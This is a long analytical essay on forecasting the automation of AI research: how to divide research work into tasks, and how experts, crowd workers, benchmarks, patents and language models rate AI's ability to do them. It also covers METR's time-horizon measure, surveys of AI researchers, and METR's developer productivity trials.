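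*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast that had most of the necessary parts. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon at a 50 percent success rate that METR would have measured on software tasks by the end of the year. The previous trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. By early March, METR's estimate for the leading model had risen from about 5 hours to about 12, and Cotra thought her forecast was much too low.

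The weak point was the data source, METR's test, which had few very long tasks. As a result, the 95 percent confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. We can't tell from a measurement that uncertain whether a model falls below, within or above Cotra's range.

The example below forecasts the pace of AI progress using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the current score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. In the group's model, each additional point is the same percentage increase in effective compute, so 30 points in a year would be twice the 2026 pace. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

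| Part of the forecast | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Rise in the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score among publicly released models |
| Threshold | At least 30 points |
| Date | From December 31, 2027 to December 31, 2028 |
| Data source | Central estimates on Epoch AI's website on March 31, 2029 |
| Judge | The Forecasting Research Institute, or another outside body named in advance |
| Trend baseline | A rise of 15 points, with a 10 percent chance of 30 or more |
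| Forecast | A 25 percent chance of 30 or more |
| Slowdowns | The forecast stands even if a company or government deliberately slows development |

The trend baseline matters because simple extrapolation did almost as well as the BLS's occupational forecasts. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 30-point rise in the index a 25% chance scores 0.56 if it happens and 0.06 if it doesn't, while a baseline of 10% scores 0.81 and 0.01. A single result could easily be luck, so the forecaster should make similar statements for several thresholds and years.

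This forecast covers only the pace of progress in public models. A separate question should cover whether AI caused any acceleration, for instance whether METR attributes at least half of it to AI. Otherwise a boom in chip spending could make the forecaster look right about automation, much as "do not call" registries made Frey and Osborne look right about telemarketers.

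## Dividing AI research into tasks

Forecasting what share of AI research will be automated requires listing the tasks involved and deciding how finely to divide them. Engineering could be one entry or fifty, including tasks as narrow as restarting a training run that crashed overnight. A longer list takes more effort to maintain, because someone who knows the work has to rate every entry again whenever models improve. The level of detail also affects the forecast, much as economists' estimates changed when they stopped rating whole occupations and looked at what individual workers did.

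### O\*NET's 15 tasks

AI researchers have no O\*NET occupation of their own. O\*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search* puts machine learning research scientists in the same occupation as data scientists and computer science professors. The site's page *Computer and Information Research Scientists* describes people in this occupation as conducting fundamental research "as theorists, designers, or inventors".

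The *Computer and Information Research Scientists* entry lists 15 tasks, the first of which is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software." Epoch AI objects that almost everything an AI engineer does involves software. Other tasks include scheduling work, judging whether project plans are feasible, and meeting managers and vendors to resolve problems.

Two people could reasonably give the first task different ratings on the 2023 rubric from Eloundou and colleagues. One pictures a script that crashes with a clear error message, which a language model alone could help fix in half the time, and rates the task 1. The other pictures a model that has become worse at mathematics for no obvious reason, and rates it 0. The average is 0.5, which is the rubric's score for a task that AI could speed up with additional software, but neither rater thinks that describes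 the task. With only 15 tasks, reclassifying one also changes the exposed share by almost 7 percentage points.

### Epoch AI's sixty tasks

Epoch AI based its more detailed list on earlier research and brainstorming. Each of the six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate) has its own inputs and outputs. For example, the "run" phase might start with a finished test and its supporting code and end with a set of results.

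That phase has three parts, each containing several tasks. Run monitoring means watching training and testing in progress, catching problems and correcting them. Hardware operations means keeping large clusters of chips working and in use. Inference reliability engineering means keeping the systems that answer users' requests fast and stable.

Epoch AI considered arranging the list by stages of model development instead, such as pre-training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text, and post-training, which refines its behavior. It decided against this because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, would appear under several stages and others would fit none.

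It then rated every task from 0 to 5 according to how far current AI automates it:

| Rating | What AI contributes | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional help with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Meaningful speed-ups or improvements to parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| 3 | Large chunks of the task | Direct closely, make the decisions and join the pieces together |
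| 4 | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

One example is watching a training run overnight. At 1, an engineer sometimes asks a chatbot what an error message means. At 3, an agent reads the logs and drafts fixes, and the engineer decides which to apply. At 5, the agent finds the fault and restarts the run without human help.

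A tool that halves an engineer's time on a task gets the top score under the 2023 rubric, but it may get only a 2 on Epoch AI's scale if the engineer still drives the work and reviews all of it. A forecaster who treats a high exposure score as near-complete automation could therefore overestimate automation by three levels. The levels are also unevenly spaced. Moving from 4 to 5 removes the human supervisor, which matters far more to a forecast of full automation than moving from 0 to 1.

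Epoch AI split a task if it judged that AI would plausibly automate some parts much earlier than others. It also divided work more finely when the work depends on research taste, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire it. Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, and one task that depends on it is deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training method.

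The splitting rule is sensible but somewhat circular. Writing a task list for forecasting automation requires first guessing when AI will automate the parts of each task. Someone who wrongly expects AI to automate two kinds of work at the same time will list them as one entry, and the rating may never reveal the mistake.

Splitting tasks also changes any forecast that counts them. Suppose a list has four tasks and AI does one of them, writing experiment code, for an automated share of 25 percent. Dividing coding into four smaller tasks, all of which AI does, raises the share to four out of seven, or 57 percent, even though AI does the same work as before. Epoch AI's extra detail about taste probably lowers the share by adding tasks that are hard for AI. The automated share on Epoch AI's list is therefore useful mainly for comparison with the same list at another date.

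Weighting tasks by researchers' hours avoids this problem, because splitting a task doesn't change the total time people spend on it. But hours are a poor measure of importance. Owen found that choosing research directions takes relatively little dedicated time yet is crucial to how productive a project is.

### A coarser division from interviews

Owen made his list by asking eight AI researchers and engineers in 2024 about their daily work. Their answers fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Within the first four, he identified eight kinds of work and summarized how easily AI might automate each.

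| Kind of work | Prospects for automation in 2024 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Harder | It requires deep reasoning and new ideas |
| Detailed planning | Unclear | Interviewees disagreed about how formulaic it is |
| Prototype engineering | Easier | Coding assistants were likely to keep improving |
| Performance engineering | Unclear | Opinions differed on AI's reasoning and reliability |
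| Debugging | Easier | People can check a repair more easily, and even simple ones help |
| Organizing distributed training | Unclear | Training data leaves out many of the details |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | The work is often repetitive |
| Analyzing results | Harder | It requires reliable reasoning about new situations |

The interviewees differed widely about the pace of automation. Two expected agents to carry out experiments from a plain-language description within five years, which might cover half or more of their own work. Another called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper bound. Yet all eight expected automation in that period to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging. As with the occupational scores, people may find it easier to rank tasks by their exposure to automation than to predict how much of the work AI will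 do or when.

Dividing the work into eight categories separates prototypes from large systems that have to run efficiently, a distinction missing from O\*NET's first task. But each category combines different abilities. Owen's monitoring category, for example, includes both detecting problems and resolving them. A single rating for monitoring would not distinguish an agent that notices every fault but repairs only the familiar ones from an agent that does both moderately well.

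### Dividing by length

METR's time horizon groups work by how long it takes a skilled person, regardless of the type of work. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the version of the measure with a 50 percent success rate in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. METR's shorter account of the work, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), explains that they used length because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

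For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to human working time. A simple form is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent time horizon and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model should complete 80 percent of 30-minute tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

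METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also requires a task to be a coherent unit that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system can be one long task, because each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Epoch AI would split such a task if AI might master its parts at different times, whereas METR keeps it whole to test whether a model can carry information from one part to the next.

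Forecasters can extrapolate from task length, which they can't yet do with Epoch AI's ratings. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

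However, the unit is less regular than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. People also work at different speeds. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move a time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A two-hour horizon could then be anything from about 50 minutes to more than four and a half hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis.

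A bigger limitation for forecasting research is that tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knows only that a research task takes two hours can't tell which group it belongs to.

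The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing good tests is part of AI research, so a model with a week-long time horizon on software tasks can still lack an ability that a laboratory needs every day.

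Most of METR's tasks are also easier to begin than real work, because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's data. Part of this gap may arise because METR's figures describe people new to a project, such as freelancers or recent hires. An experienced OpenAI researcher might need an hour for a task that takes an outsider a day, because the outsider first has to learn how the code works.

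Epoch AI's categories specify the kind of task but not its length. "Writing experiment code" could take ten minutes or two months, and AI might deserve a 5 for the ten-minute task and a 2 for the two-month one. A forecaster could rate each kind of task at several lengths, but sixty kinds at four lengths would require 240 ratings, and each would need updating.

### What an average of 52 percent conceals

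Suppose a laboratory has two kinds of engineering task, checking training runs and writing code for the systems that serve models to users, and each task takes a skilled person three hours. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that AI agents succeed at 79 percent of the checking tasks and 25 percent of the coding tasks (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). If the laboratory does equal numbers of both, the average success rate is (79 + 25) / 2, or 52 percent.

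On average, agents have a roughly even chance of completing a three-hour engineering task, but they are more reliable than that with training runs and far less reliable with serving code. A manager who relied only on the average would misjudge how much to trust them with either kind of work.

The forecaster would also overestimate how often agents can finish a project that needs both tasks. If success on one task were independent of success on the other, a 52 percent chance on each would mean that agents complete both 27 percent of the time. The actual rates of 79 and 25 percent would give about 20 percent.

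Extrapolating the average would be riskier still. If agents became perfect at checking runs and no better at writing serving code, the average would rise from 52 to 62.5 percent. Three quarters of the serving tasks would still need a person, even though the rise would look like steady progress towards automating engineering. The average can even rise without any improvement in AI. If researchers started giving agents three checking tasks for every serving task, the average would rise to 65.5 percent.

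The best argument for Epoch AI's splitting rule is that rating the two kinds of work separately prevents these errors. The 25 percent might itself be an average of easy serving tasks that agents nearly always complete and hard ones that they almost never do. A forecaster should keep dividing tasks as long as the parts' success rates differ enough to change the forecast and there are enough attempts to measure them.

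### The work between the tasks

Very fine divisions create a different problem. Suppose a research project has ten steps, and an agent succeeds at each 95 percent of the time. A rater judging each step separately would call all ten nearly automated. But if the failures are independent and the agent never corrects them, it completes the whole project only about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). An agent that notices its own mistakes would do better, but ratings of individual steps don't measure that ability.

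The steps may also leave out some of the work. Eloundou and colleagues concede that a division into tasks might systematically omit skills "tacitly required for competent performance of a job". Lund and colleagues add judgement, trust, working relationships and the way one task leads into another. In the earlier example of a team testing a stricter filter on its training text, someone may remember that a similar jump in mathematics scores last spring came from test questions leaking into the training data. Remembering this could save the team weeks, but it would be hard to assign to "design" or "analyze", and nobody would think to list it as a task.

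Some of Owen's interviewees gave a related reason why AI might not take over even the coding it can do. Researchers may need to understand in detail how an experiment works. If they learn this by writing the code, handing that work to an agent could make them worse at interpreting the results. Separate ratings for coding and analysis would not reflect this connection.

Lund and colleagues describe a study by Yin and others (2026) in which three recent language models applied the 2023 rubric. The models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that combine mental and physical work. Their ratings of purely physical or purely linguistic work were more stable. Directing a research project resembles supervision, so ratings of it may be among the least reliable, and forecasters should be especially cautious about them.

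Tests on realistic work also suggest that success on well-defined tasks doesn't capture everything such work requires. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole than when it uses automatic checks. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two that lead its Capabilities Index.

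Task lists can still be useful for AI research, and their omission of the context and handovers that connect tasks may matter less there than in many other jobs. Much of a laboratory's context exists as code, logs and messages that an agent could read, whereas a nurse's knowledge of a patient may never be recorded on a computer. An agent that carries out a whole project also avoids some of the handovers that people need. But these advantages appear only when agents work on whole projects. Forecasters therefore need trials of complete projects to show whether agents can combine the tasks, along with task ratings to help explain where agents fail.

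### Tasks that disappear

The tasks that make up AI research will change during the forecast period. Lund and colleagues note that O\*NET's staff have added, dropped and re-rated tasks in twelve quarterly updates since 2023. AI research changes faster than most occupations. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo that summarizes an experiment's main lessons. Human colleagues need such memos, but AI systems might share what they have learned in some other way. The task could then disappear without any AI becoming good at it, and a forecaster waiting for it to be rated 5 would never see that rating.

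AI has already changed how developers obtain training data. Owen points to models that generate training data for other models and to models that help supervise training. Both can reduce the need for people to write or label examples. O\*NET has no separate category for workers who write or label examples, so a forecaster who relied on its occupations would have had nowhere to record the change.

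New methods could also reduce the need for abilities that AI lacks. A researcher with good taste might pick the most promising of twenty ideas, but a laboratory with cheap agents and spare computing power could test small versions of all twenty. Research taste would then matter less, even if AI never acquired it. Testing every idea would be much harder when each test is expensive, as with the largest training runs, so choosing well would remain valuable there. Epoch AI therefore says it would need to know which tasks AI must automate before an intelligence explosion could begin, and that these might not include every task people do now.

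Automation can also create new tasks. Researchers who delegate their coding to agents have to specify the work, check the results and decide how much freedom to give the agents. If a forecaster leaves these tasks off the list, the automated share can approach 100 percent while people are still busy with them. Adding them halfway through makes later figures impossible to compare with earlier ones.

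One solution is to score the forecast on the original list and separately record how many hours researchers spend on work that isn't on it. Suppose that by 2028 AI does 90 percent of the work on a 2026 list, measured in the hours it would take people, but researchers spend most of their day on tasks not on the list. The forecaster may have been right about the old tasks, but would need a new list to estimate the share of research still done by people.

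## Rating how far AI can do each task

To turn a list of tasks into a forecast, someone has to judge how far AI can do each one. Researchers have taken these judgements from experts, paid members of the public, test scores, patents and language models. Exposure estimates for the same tasks can differ several-fold depending on the source.

### Five sources of ratings

Experts can quickly assign yes-or-no labels like those from Frey and Osborne's workshop, using anything they know about the technology. But nobody else can see how they arrived at a label.

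Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock replaced the single verdict with 23 narrower questions, answered by crowd workers, who are paid small sums to do tasks online. One question was whether it matters that people believe the output came from a human. A reader who doubts a score can look up the answers behind it. But crowd workers may know little about machine learning or the job.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from AI's progress on standard tests, called benchmarks. An occupation scores high if it relies on abilities that they linked to many AI applications, such as image recognition. They first made the links themselves, with advice from computer science students, and later used a crowd survey. In principle, new test results can update the scores. But *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the three researchers rescaled the scores of 774 occupations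 to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 1 therefore means that an occupation is more exposed than most, and the average would still be 0 if AI could do twice as much.

Webb's matching of patents to task descriptions relies less on opinion, and a patent suggests that somebody expected to use the invention. However, the patents he used predate generative AI, and AI laboratories may never patent much of what they build for their own use.

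Eloundou and colleagues used language models alongside people to rate tasks. Language models can rate every task in O\*NET far faster than people could, and other researchers can easily repeat the ratings with a newer model.

Epoch AI collected examples of what each method rates high and low:

| Source of ratings | Rated high | Rated low |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels, extended by a statistical model | Telemarketers, insurance underwriters, hand sewers | Recreational therapists, emergency management directors |
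| Crowd answers to a rubric | Concierges, mechanical drafters, morticians | Massage therapists, archaeologists, animal scientists |
| Benchmarks linked to abilities | Genetic counselors, actuaries, financial examiners | Dancers, fitness trainers |
| Patents | Optometrists, chemical engineers, power plant operators | Mail carriers, food preparation workers, college teachers |
| People and GPT-4 using a rubric | Mathematicians, accountants, journalists | Athletes, agricultural equipment operators |

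### Eight percent in common

Epoch AI also compared the scores occupation by occupation. Among the measures designed for AI, the crowd rubric and the benchmark measure agreed best, and even there one explained only 8 percent of the variation in the other. The remaining pairs were uncorrelated. (Eloundou and colleagues had not released their data, so the comparison leaves them out.)

Explaining 8 percent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, two measures with that correlation put an occupation in the same half of the ranking about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

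Some of the measures may be wrong, or each may capture a different part of what AI can do. A study of job advertisements offers some evidence for the second explanation. Acemoglu and others found that companies with more exposed work hired more AI specialists and fewer people for the exposed roles. This held for the patent, benchmark and crowd measures, though less reliably for the crowd measure. These three ratings are nearly unrelated, so they could all predict hiring if each identified different jobs that AI was affecting. They could also predict it if all three picked up something else that influenced hiring.

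The measures differ in their questions as well as their raters. A forecaster who combines them would be averaging answers to different questions, so it makes sense to choose the question before the raters.

### Doubts about the 70 labels

Many later estimates relied on the experts' labels. Coelli and Borland object that Frey and Osborne never explained how the workshop combined its members' opinions, and that the members seem to have had little information about the jobs.

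Their main example is the decision to label accountants and auditors fully automatable. O\*NET lists 17 tasks for this occupation, including interviewing workers to check that a company is following the law, judging whether its activities match its objectives, and designing the accounting systems that would automate the work. The label meant that equipment available in 2013 could do all 17 tasks.

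Other labels look doubtful too. The workshop labelled surveyors, technical writers and judicial law clerks as automatable. It gave taxi drivers the same label at a time when no company carried paying passengers in driverless cars. It labelled concierges as not automatable, but the crowd workers later rated their work among the most suitable for machine learning.

Some of these labels may look more accurate now. Accountants were among the most exposed occupations in the 2023 language-model ratings. But those ratings measure time saved, while the workshop's label applied only if a machine could do the whole job.

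The wording of the workshop's question may have caused some of the errors. The question was whether equipment could do the work "conditional on the availability of big data", but Coelli and Borland point out that collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations the workshop labelled automatable, 12 depend on getting information at least as much as the average occupation does. The same wording would be especially misleading for AI research, where much of the job is running experiments to obtain data that don't yet exist.

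Coelli and Borland also suspect that technology experts overestimate the effects of technology, much as surgeons have overestimated the benefits of their own operations, but they offer no direct evidence that the experts at Oxford did so.

Frey and Osborne labelled only occupations they felt highly confident about, to reduce subjective bias. This probably removed some arbitrary guesses. But people can be confident and wrong, as Frey and Osborne seem to have been about accountants, and labelling only the clear cases leaves a statistical model to estimate the rest. In AI research, raters might be confident that AI can restart a crashed training run and that it can't yet set a laboratory's research agenda. But a forecast depends heavily on the work in between, such as finding out why a model has become worse at mathematics.

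### The same rubric, different language models

Written rules should make ratings depend less on who does the rating, but raters still disagree. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 and the human raters in the 2023 study agreed on 66 percent of some 2,000 work activities. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Two raters who each sorted activities into three classes at random, in shares of 45, 41 and 14 percent, would agree about 39 percent of the time.

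Newer models also disagree with one another. Yin and others gave the 2023 rubric to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) reports that pairs of these models agreed on 57 to 73 percent of task labels, and that the average exposure score for the same tasks ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model. Lund and colleagues see this disagreement as a sign that the rubric was tuned to GPT-4. They quote Yin and others' warning that the measurement is "itself a function of the technology it seeks to evaluate".

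Henseke and colleagues investigated which changes matter most. They had nine language models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of British occupations. Pairs of models ranked these 1,100 combinations similarly, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but some models gave much higher ratings than others. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was less than 0.1 percent with one model's ratings and 38 percent with another's.

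They also measured how consistently the ratings ranked the combinations when only one thing changed. A value of 1 means the ranking stayed the same:

| What changed | Consistency of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Nothing but chance, same model | 0.89 to 0.96 |
| Wording of the instructions | 0.85 |
| Model version, OpenAI | 0.84 |
| Company that made the model | 0.76 |
| Model version, Google | 0.75 |

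Asking one model the same question repeatedly makes its ratings look more reliable than they are. Its answers hardly change, but a different version from the same company may rank the work quite differently.

Using several models helps. If one rater's ratings have a reliability of r, meaning the share of their variation that comes from real differences between tasks, the average of n raters has a reliability of

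nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Henseke and colleagues found r = 0.75 for a single model. At that value, the formula gives 0.90 for three raters and 0.96 for nine, so most of the improvement comes from the first few raters. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent.

That assumption is the weak point. Suppose AI can do 30 percent of a task, but all nine models overestimate this by about 20 points because they learned from the same enthusiastic articles. Their estimates will average close to 50 percent and vary little, so the average will look reliable. Henseke and colleagues warn that comparing the models with each other cannot reveal such a shared error. The same applies to human experts who read the same papers and work at the same few companies.

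In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) compared ratings with people's actual use of Claude. Among tasks rated feasible in 2023, a task with recorded use had a higher 2023 rating than one without it 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance. When ratings from seven newer models were averaged, the figure was 64 to 67 percent. Some of the improvement came from the averages having a finer scale than the original three scores, but most of it remained after rounding.

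More specific questions may also help. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink asked how easily a company could train AI to do each task by reinforcement learning, in which the AI practices and gets rewarded for success. They had a model rule out physical tasks, then score the rest on eight points, including whether a computer can check the result and how soon feedback arrives. Across occupations, the main model's scores correlated at about 0.97 with those of two other models.

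This is much better agreement than Yin and others found, although correlations are only roughly comparable with shares of identical labels. Physical work also makes agreement easier. About 44 percent of tasks scored zero because they need a body, which is easy to judge for a task like dishwashing. Almost no AI research task would score zero for that reason. Correlations for individual tasks were lower, at 0.87 to 0.90, and those also include the physical tasks.

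### Giving raters evidence

Most language-model ratings rely on what the model learned in training. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) instead gave models news articles and research abstracts about current AI, along with information about each workplace. Raising the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers changed more than 20 percent of the ratings when the model lacked this evidence, but fewer than 1.6 percent when the model had it.

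Stable answers can still be wrong, since news coverage might exaggerate what AI can do. When the two kinds of label differed, human and automated judges preferred the evidence-based one in over 72 percent of cases. But *Who Counts as Exposed?* found that such evidence mainly lowers the ratings and does not clearly improve their order. The evidence cut the number of Americans in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 69 million to 39 million, averaged over seven models.

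For AI research, there is better evidence than news articles. A laboratory has logs of what its agents attempted and how often people accepted the results. Raters who see those logs could rely on recorded performance rather than reputation, although the logs cover only tasks that someone chose to delegate.

### Credit for software nobody has built

Raters can agree about what AI does today and still disagree about how to score a task that needs extra software. The 2023 study gave such tasks half credit. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the number of American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 with other amounts of credit:

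| Credit for tasks that need more software or image recognition | 2023 ratings | Seven newer models with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The newer models' count rises much less than the 2023 count because they put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in this class, compared with 41 percent in 2023. Their rubric also assumes a more capable system, one that can browse the web and use office software.

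Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle how much credit to give a task that AI could do only with additional software, because they consider it a value judgement. That is true of an index with no date, but data can settle a dated forecast, because the software will either exist by the date or not. Suppose an agent could diagnose failed training runs if it had access to a laboratory's logs and permission to restart jobs. A rater can estimate the chance that the laboratory will have connected the agent by the end of 2027. That chance is probably higher than the chance of a furniture shop or hospital connecting a similar agent, since the laboratory's engineers build such software as part of their job.

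### AI researchers on their own field

Participants in the Oxford workshop judged other people's jobs. Asking AI researchers about AI research avoids that problem, but the largest surveys of the field show that it creates new ones.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and compared the results with earlier rounds. They asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the dates by which the combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance:

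| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two dates were between 69 and 104 years apart, although they should be close because an occupation consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, which may have led people to think of more obstacles.

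Forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. In 2023, people who named a year for a given probability gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to do all tasks within 17 years, compared with 34 years for people who gave probabilities for given years.

The surveys also asked about AI researchers. The expected date of full automation for AI researchers moved earlier after 2016, while the dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople moved later. Among people who named years, the typical estimate for AI researchers then fell by about 22 years between 2022 and 2023. The estimate for surgeons fell by 6 years, and the one for truck drivers hardly changed.

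Even after that drop, respondents placed the automation of AI researchers later than 2047, their date for all tasks, though earlier than 2116. Taken literally, these dates mean that machines would do every task better than people years before they could do AI research. Respondents may also have found the question unusually hard, since more people skipped it than any other, though 90 percent still answered. When asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, they named computer and mathematical jobs most often. Coelli and Borland suspect that technology experts generally exaggerate what machines can do. If so, they don't seem to do this when judging their own work.

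These surveys are three years old, but newer ones have not produced a much earlier date. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a median expert date of 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its respondents and definition differ from those of Grace and colleagues, so we can't tell from the two dates whether opinion has changed.

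People do better with narrower questions about the near future. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at predictions of AI's scores on tests of research and development. The median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate. These forecasters expected general human-level AI much sooner than the researchers in the large surveys did. Their success with test scores suggests that it is better to ask raters about specific tasks and dates, though it doesn't establish that the forecasters are right about when human-level AI will arrive.

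Interviews let researchers explain their answers. Owen's eight interviewees agreed that engineering would be automated first but disagreed widely about the pace. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 25 interviews from August and September 2025. Seventeen interviewees described AI progressing from coding assistant to autonomous researcher. One said a model that is really good at coding is almost already very good at machine-learning research. The interviewees disagreed about how soon this would happen, and academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies.

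That split may arise because company researchers have seen better models, or because they have a stake in believing in them. Half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies not to release models that can do AI research, but to use them internally. If they are right, academics will be rating weaker systems than the ones companies use for AI research.

The participants were also an unusual group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are good evidence about the arguments researchers find persuasive, but they provide little evidence of how common each view is across the profession.

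### What developers believed and what METR measured

All these ratings are opinions, even those about tools people use every day. In early 2025, METR tested how accurate such opinions are. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which typically took about two hours each. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

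The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20 percent. AI had actually increased the time by 19 percent. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a reduction of 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

The sample was small, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The developers also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute. But the trial is strong evidence that experienced people can misjudge whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

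METR's earlier result no longer describes current tools. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original group took 18 percent less time with AI (plausible range 38 percent less to 9 percent more). New recruits took 4 percent less (plausible range 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

METR believes these figures understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. In February 2026, METR concluded that developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but that its data gave only weak evidence of how much, and it began redesigning the experiment.

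So the 2025 slowdown should not lower anyone's estimate of what AI can do in late 2026. It is still a reason to distrust self-reports, including the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in an internal survey. Developers may well be much faster now, but we can't tell how much faster from their impressions.

### A procedure for rating research tasks

A forecaster can reduce these problems by writing out each question in full before asking anyone to answer it. The example below uses invented numbers.

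| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Find and repair the fault that stopped a small model from improving in training |
| Length | Three hours for an engineer who knows the code |
| AI system | A named model that can read the logs and restart the run |
| Standard | An experienced colleague accepts the repair without redoing any of it |
| Question | Out of 100 such tasks, how many would the system complete alone? |
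| Ratings by five people | 40, 55, 60, 70, 80 |
| Ratings by three language models | 65, 75, 85 |
| Trial | 22 successes in 40 attempts |

Raters should estimate a number of successes, which can be checked in a trial. With a label such as "mostly automated", they would have to decide what "mostly" means. The human raters should include people who do the work and people outside the company, and the model raters should come from different developers and generations. Each rater should answer before seeing the other ratings, so that one confident rater doesn't sway the rest.

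The forecaster should publish every rating and calculate a separate forecast for each rater who covered the whole list. Henseke and colleagues did this with the nine models they used as raters. They found that pay in more exposed British occupations fell relative to pay in less exposed ones after 2022, whichever model supplied the ratings. After they allowed for remote work, their result for job vacancies was positive with seven models and negative with two. A single average would have hidden how much the vacancy result depended on the rater.

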